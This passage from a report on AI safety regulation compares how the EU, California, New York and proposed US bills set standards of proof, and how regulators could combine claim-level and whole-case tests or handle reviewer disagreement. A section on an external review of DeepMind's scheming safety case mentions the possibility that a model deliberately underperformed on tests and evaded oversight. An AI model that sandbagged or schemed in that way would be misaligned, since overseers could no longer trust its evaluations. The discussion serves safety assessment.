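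A formal case could depend on whether the companies had properly assessed the risks of their own testing. The decision would be the first official view on how good a risk assessment has to be. The companies have a possible defence, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research or development "before they are placed on the market". But Article 55 explicitly covers risks that arise from a model's development, so the outcome may depend on whether the models involved were already on the market. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers disputed whether the Act applied to these incidents at all.

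### Publishing a plan and proving safety

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four duties for certain developers:

1. publish a frontier AI framework, which describes how the company manages catastrophic risks;
2. publish a report before making a new frontier model available;
3. send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services;
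4. report critical safety incidents.

None of these requires a developer to show that a model is safe. According to the official digest of the bill, which CalMatters reproduces, a large developer must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. Because it must implement the framework, a developer that ignores its own rules breaks the law. But the developer writes those rules. If its framework allowed a release whenever staff thought a catastrophe less likely than not, it could follow the framework and still release a model with a 40% chance of causing one.

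The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill called this approach "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That standard would have applied to the model's overall danger, though courts would have had to decide what was unreasonable.

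New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026. The amended law closely follows California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Large developers must publish safety protocols, and "large" is now defined by revenue instead of computing power. For a standard of proof, the main difference from California's law is that New York's Department of Financial Services gets broad power to make rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The department might use that power to ask for better arguments in the published protocols, though the law is built around transparency.

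Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this as the right place to start, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good argument against making every developer prove a fixed list of claims, and the NRC's experience with nuclear waste supports it, but it is a weaker argument against making developers justify their conclusions. The EU's Code requires that justification and lets each company choose its own argument.

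### Bills in Congress

Several 2026 proposals would give the federal government more power over frontier models, but most would have it check or stop models rather than approve them. A bipartisan June bill would require audits of the leading developers twice a year and freeze state laws on AI development for three years (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). A July bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). In September, senators were negotiating a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

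Anthropic's draft bill has the most specific test. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that a judge in Washington could stop a model only if it posed an "imminent threat" of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. This appears to put the burden of proof on the government. If the judge applied the usual civil standard, a model with a 40% chance of killing 100 people next week would stay on the market. By the cost-of-errors formula, leaving it there makes sense only if blocking a safe model is at least two-thirds as bad as allowing a deadly one.

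One argument for putting the burden of proof on the government is that a cautious regulator could otherwise hold back useful models indefinitely, with few consequences for itself. But before a release, the developer has nearly all the evidence, so the government would struggle to prove an imminent threat from a model that hardly anyone outside the company had used.

The Ban Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would reverse the burden of proof. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reports that companies would need permission from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence even to work on "advanced" AI, which the department's secretary would define. They would also have to give the department complete access to their facilities. Wilkins does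 not report any test that a company would have to pass to get a permit. Without one, the secretary could require one company to prove every claim in its safety case but judge the next company's case as a whole.

The table compares these rules. An empty cell marks a point that the law, or the reporting on a bill, leaves open.

| Rule | Who must show it | What they must show | To what degree | To whom |
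|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, developers following the Code | Developer | Each identified risk and the overall risk are acceptable | With an "appropriate" safety margin | AI Office |
| EU, other developers | Developer | It complies with Article 55 by other means | "Adequate" | Commission |
| EU, request for further safeguards | Commission | An evaluation points to a systemic risk | "Serious and substantiated concern" | |
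| California, SB 53 | Developer | What its safety plans and risk assessments are | | The public and the Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developer | What its safety protocols are | | The public |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Government | An imminent threat of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage | | A judge |
| Ban Superintelligence Act (bill) | Developer | | | Department of Artificial Intelligence |

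## How could a regulator combine the two standards?

The EU's Code comes closest to using both standards, but it applies them to risks, not to the claims behind each risk. For a single safety case, a regulator could set minimum standards for individual claims as well as a threshold for the top claim. It could instead limit the total doubt allowed and divide that allowance among the claims, or check each claim against specific objections and then compare explanations of all the evidence.

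### Floors and a threshold for the whole case

A regulator could set a minimum probability for every supporting claim and a separate standard of proof for the top claim. Suppose the minimum is 90% and the standard for the top claim is 95%. A reviewer of the cyberattack case gives each of the five supporting claims a 95% probability, so all five pass. If the claims are independent, the probability that they are all true is only 77.4%, so the regulator refuses unless the developer has other evidence that the model is harmless.

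The floor made no difference here, because a case that needs all five claims can reach 95% only if every claim does. A floor matters when someone miscalculates the overall figure, for example by averaging the claims' figures, which can hide a weak claim. It also saves work, because the regulator can return the case as soon as it finds a necessary claim below the floor.

Applying a floor to every claim can lead a regulator to reject a good safety case that has more than one line of argument, because two lines that each fall below the floor may be strong enough together. The regulator should apply the floor only to claims that must be true for the case to succeed, such as the claim that at least one of the lines holds.

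Some recent proposals include the threshold but not the floors. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) describes a safety case as showing that the likelihood of a catastrophe is below an acceptable threshold. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that regulators could eventually authorise high-risk models based on independent tests. If the tests did not show that a model was acceptably safe, the regulator could order more tests, more safeguards or further training, so it would not have to refuse a case that missed the threshold.

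*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes that outsiders check whether a company follows its own safety framework. Passing would not show that a model is safe, but a regulator could refuse to consider a safety case from a company that failed.

### A doubt budget

A regulator can also start from the total doubt it will accept and give each claim a share. Here is one way to divide 5 percentage points in the cyberattack case:

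| Claim | Share of the doubt | Certainty required |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The tests cover the kinds of help that matter | 1.5 points | 98.5% |
| 2. The tests drew out the model's full ability | 1.5 points | 98.5% |
| 3. The model scored below the danger line | 0.5 points | 99.5% |
| 4. A score below the line means no material help | 1 point | 99% |
| 5. Nothing relevant will change during the release period | 0.5 points | 99.5% |

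If every claim stays within its share of the doubt, the top claim is at least 95% certain. This holds however the claims depend on one another, because the chance that at least one is false cannot exceed the sum of the doubts. Claims 1 and 2 get the largest shares because they are hard to prove. Claim 5 is hard to prove too, but the developer can make it more certain by asking for a shorter approval, since less will change in three months than in a year.

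Suppose claim 2 reaches only 97%. That leaves 3 points of doubt, twice its share. If the other claims use their full shares, the total doubt is 6.5 points, so the regulator can count on only 93.5% and the case fails. The developer could improve its tests until claim 2 reaches 98.5%, or it could save 1.5 points by reducing the doubts about claims 1 and 4 to 0.5 points each. Either change would bring the total back to 5 points.

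The guarantee depends only on the total, so the regulator could allow transfers of allowance between claims. It might still limit them, because a developer may find it easier to persuade a reviewer to transfer half a point than to produce new evidence. A developer gains nothing by splitting a claim, because the parts have to share the original claim's allowance.

The budget covers only doubts that someone has listed. If the five claims leave out a way in which the model could help an attacker, all five can be true while the top claim is false. Aircraft engineers have the same problem, because a failure they overlook gets no share of the target. A regulator could reserve one of the 5 points for the claim that the list is complete. But the developer would then have to justify 99% confidence that it had missed nothing important, which may be harder than proving any of the other claims.

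A budget also rejects some good cases. Suppose each of five claims has 2 points of doubt, and only because the team that produced all the evidence may have been careless. The doubts add up to 10 points and the case fails, although the chance that at least one claim is false is only 2%. The regulator should let the developer argue that the doubts overlap, and treat that argument as a further claim with its own doubt.

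Barrett and colleagues' method for deciding which defeaters to investigate first would suit a budget, though they did not propose one. They consider how likely each defeater is to prove correct, how much work it would take to find out, and how much confidence would rise if it proved wrong. In their example of taking a model offline after a new kind of attack, they assumed that refuting one defeater would raise confidence in a claim about detection from 60% to 85%, and that refuting another would raise confidence in a claim about the shutdown from 80% to 90%. Together, these would remove 35 of the example's 150 points of doubt, leaving 115, which is far above any sensible budget.

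### Check, then compare

A regulator can do without most of these numbers. It can first require each claim to survive every defeater raised against it. It can then consider all the evidence together and approve the system only if no plausible explanation of that evidence involves the system being unsafe.

Suppose critics of the cyberattack case object that the testers left out a tool, that the scoring script has a bug and that the danger line is too high. The developer repeats the tests with the tool and corrects the script, and the model still scores low. The developer also runs a trial in which beginners fail to carry out an attack with the model's help, and all five claims survive the objections.

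A reviewer then asks what else could explain all of these results. She suggests that a filter blocking attack code was on during both the tests and the trial, although the released model will not have one. This mistake would explain the low scores and the beginners' failure even if the model were dangerous. Reviewers who took the claims one at a time could easily have missed it, because they would have used the trial to answer doubts about the tests. The explanation is no longer plausible if the developer's records show that the filter was off, but if there are no records, the developer has to repeat the work.

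The outside review of Google DeepMind's scheming case is the closest published example of this design. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the reviewers settled what the case covered, looked for defeaters in every step and weighed the evidence. The last step was to assess confidence in the top claim, but they did not reach it because too many defeaters remained.

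They also graded the evidence in words instead of publishing probabilities, which they thought too subjective when the pieces of evidence overlapped. The company's tests gave "moderate confirmation" that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show the stealth of the most skilled humans on the test tasks, but only "weak confirmation" that it lacked such stealth in real use. The safety case depended on the second claim, so a regulator that asked only whether the model had failed the tests would have overestimated the evidence.

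One of the reviewers' three counter-cases included a rival explanation, that the model might have deliberately underperformed. Another was that people may be unable to oversee an AI that works much faster than they do, and the last was that tests of a model are not enough without evidence about how the company builds and manages it. Such a gap in the evidence can be a good reason to refuse a case, but it is not an unsafe explanation of the results, so a regulator using this design would have to address it when checking the claims.

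The reviewers thought that closer contact with the company would have let them reject the case early and ask for the missing information first. They also recommended that each reviewer assess the risks alone before reading the developer's assessment or joining a group discussion.

### Strengths and weaknesses

| | Floors and a threshold | Doubt budget | Check, then compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong approvals** | If reviewers overestimate the top claim | If the list omits a doubt or the figures are too low | If nobody thinks of the true explanation |
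| **Wrong refusals** | If a floor applies to a claim the case can do without | If doubts overlap and the regulator counts each in full | If critics can block a case with far-fetched explanations |
| **Splitting a claim** | Can beat a floor but not the threshold | Gains nothing | Does not affect the comparison |
| **Parallel lines of argument** | Count towards the threshold | Each line's doubt can count by half | An unsafe explanation has to account for both |
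| **Numbers needed** | One for each claim and one for the whole | Very precise ones for every claim | Rough judgements of plausibility |
| **Reason for a failure** | Clear for a floor, less so for the threshold | The claims that used too much doubt | A named defeater or explanation |

The main weakness of a doubt budget is that it needs precise numbers. Over 100 claims, a reviewer with a true error rate of 3% will be wrong about three times, and one with a rate of 1.5% once or twice. Chance could easily hide that difference, so a regulator would need the outcomes of many hundreds of similar claims to tell whether claim 2 deserves 97% or 98.5% confidence.

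Barrett and colleagues suggest getting probabilities from several language models acting as an expert panel. Their procedure adapts the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, see the group's answers and revise their own. Other people could repeat the procedure and inspect the reasoning, which they cannot easily do with one expert's private judgement. But models trained on similar material may all make the same mistake, and repeating the procedure would only reproduce it. A regulator would still have to compare the estimates with what later happened.

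A developer may challenge a refusal in court. Under a budget, the regulator could show that claim 2 used 3 points instead of 1.5. A judge could check the addition, but would struggle to decide whether 3 was the right figure. Under check-then-compare, the judge could ask what evidence the regulator had for its unsafe explanation, and whether it had considered the developer's answer. With floors and a threshold, a developer might clear every floor and be told only that 93% is below the 95% threshold. The regulator should also publish the calculation, so the developer can see which claim to improve.

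The reasons for a check-then-compare decision are clear, but the method is poor at limiting the combined effect of many small doubts, because reviewers may dismiss unlikely explanations one at a time. A regulator could combine the two standards by keeping a rough running total of the explanations reviewers have dismissed.

### When reviewers disagree

A panel can face a similar choice between the claims and the whole case, even when no reviewer is in any doubt. Suppose three reviewers accept claims 3, 4 and 5 of the cyberattack case but disagree about the first two:

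| | Claim 1: right tests | Claim 2: full ability | Approve the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer B | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer C | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

If the panel votes on each claim, both pass two to one and the release goes ahead, but if it votes on the conclusion, the release fails two to one. Kornhauser and Sager (2004), in *The Many as One*, call this the doctrinal paradox. They found it in courts with several judges, who might disagree in this way about whether a contract was valid and whether someone broke it.

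With more claims, a panel that voted claim by claim could even approve a release that every reviewer thought it should refuse. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes a similar case, in which three employees decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They would agree only if the danger is serious, the device works and they can afford the loss. Each employee rejects a different one of these conditions, so each condition gets two votes out of three, but all three employees oppose the purchase.

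List and Pettit proved that this problem extends beyond majority voting. No voting procedure can always give a complete and consistent set of answers if it accepts every consistent combination of individual views, treats all members alike and treats all questions alike. A group has to give up one of these requirements, for example by giving one person the final say or by letting its votes on some questions decide the others.

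A regulator can also require more than a majority to decide a question, and leave it undecided when the votes fall short. List and Pettit warn that this would leave many groups unable to act. This is less of a problem for a regulator, because the developer has the burden of proof and an undecided case can fail. The arithmetic is the same as for a doubt budget. The number of reviewers who reject at least one claim cannot exceed the total number of rejections across all the claims. On a panel of 13, if no more than one member rejects each of the five claims, at least eight members, a majority, accept them all.

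### Voting on claims or on the conclusion

*A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010) points out that voting on the conclusion never approves a case that voting on the claims would refuse. If a majority accepts every claim, that same majority accepts each one when the claims are voted on separately. Voting on the conclusion is therefore stricter, but it also refuses more cases in which every claim is true.

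A model from Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, shows how large the difference can be. Suppose each of three reviewers has an 80% chance of judging each of two claims correctly, independently of the others. The panel's chance of approving the case is then:

| Claims that are actually true | Vote on each claim | Vote on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 80.3% | 70.5% |
| Only one | 9.3% | 6.9% |
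| Neither | 1.1% | 0.5% |

If cases with two true claims and cases with only one are equally common, voting on the conclusion is better when approving a bad case is more than about four times as bad as refusing a good one. Counting the cases with no true claims would lower that figure a little. Real reviewers usually read the same file and may make the same mistakes, so a regulator should not treat these percentages as a forecast.

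Bovens and Rabinowicz found that voting on the claims is usually more accurate than voting on the conclusion, and always at least as good at reaching the right answer for the right reasons. Voting on the conclusion can be more accurate when the panel is small, its members are less reliable, or the claims are often false. But this comparison treats approving an unsafe system and rejecting a safe one as equally bad, and a safety regulator seldom should.

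Voting on claims makes the panel's reasons public, so a developer or a critic knows what to challenge. But it is also easier to manipulate. A reviewer who opposes a release can vote against a claim she believes, to stop the others from approving the release. The result can depend on how the developer words its claims. Suppose one reviewer trusts only the model's filter, another trusts only the monitoring and a third trusts neither. A majority would reject the claim that the filter works and the claim that the monitoring works, but accept the claim that at least one of them works.

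Another reason to vote on the conclusion, given by Kornhauser and Sager, is that voting on each claim ignores how sure people are. Suppose approval requires 95% certainty. Reviewer A gives claims 1 and 2 a 95% probability each and votes yes to both. If the claims are independent, she is only about 90% sure that both are true, so she should vote against the release. All three reviewers would then oppose the release, but voting on the claims would still approve it. This advantage disappears if reviewers average their figures instead of combining them correctly.

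Kornhauser and Sager reject any single rule for courts and favour a "meta-vote", in which the judges first choose how to count their votes. If a safety panel did this, anyone who already knew the reviewers' views would in effect be choosing the outcome when they voted on the rule. A regulator should therefore fix the rule before the review begins.

Rogers reports in *"Issue Voting" by Multimember Appellate Courts* that U.S. Supreme Court justices have overwhelmingly voted for the outcome their own reasoning supports. But The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, describes an antitrust appeal in which Judge Thomas Ambro voted against the outcome his own reasoning supported. He thought the plaintiff, Hanover 3201 Realty, had not suffered the kind of injury the law required. His two colleagues disagreed, so he accepted their view as the court's. He agreed with Hanover on the other main issue and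 therefore voted for it. Hanover's suit survived, although two of the three judges thought it should fail.

*The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) notes that it is unclear how often such splits occur in practice. In the example with three reviewers and two true claims, the two ways of voting give different answers about 10% of the time.

### What a panel should record

The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks its medical device panels to vote on both individual claims and the overall case. For the most strictly reviewed devices, members usually vote on whether the device is safe, whether it is effective and whether its benefits outweigh its risks.

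In August 2023 an FDA panel voted on a Medtronic device that treats nerves near the kidneys to lower blood pressure. According to FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Circulatory System Devices Panel Meeting* (2023), all 13 members found the device safe and seven found it effective, but only six thought its benefits outweighed its risks. Six disagreed, one abstained, and the chair broke the tie by voting no.

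The seven who found the device effective had also found it safe, so this was not the doctrinal paradox. At least one of them accepted both claims but not the conclusion. The panel had described the benefit as small and its size in ordinary patients as uncertain, so a member could reasonably think the device effective but not worthwhile. The opposite happened in 2013, when a panel reviewing a heart failure monitor voted 7–4 that the data did not give reasonable assurance of effectiveness, then 6–4 that the benefits outweighed the risks (McCarty 2013, *FDA advisory committee*). If either panel had voted only on the separate claims, the FDA would not have learned what the panel's members thought of the device as a whole.

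These votes are advisory. The FDA approved the Medtronic device that November, according to its *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2023). To make the advice more useful, the FDA's *Procedures for Meetings of the Medical Devices Advisory Committee* (2017) has members vote at the same time, under their own names, and then explain their answers. Members who vote no should also say whether restrictions on use or other controls would change their answer.

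An AI panel could keep a similar record. Before any discussion, each reviewer would write down how sure she is of each claim, which doubts overlap and how sure she is of the conclusion. After the discussion, she would vote on both the claims and the conclusion, and explain any figure she had changed. The regulator would publish both counts, with as much of the reasoning as confidentiality allows. If the panel accepted every claim but rejected the conclusion, the regulator could refuse the case and tell the developer what to work on. In the example with three reviewers, the developer would only have to persuade Reviewer B on claim 2 or Reviewer C on claim 1 to win a majority for the release.
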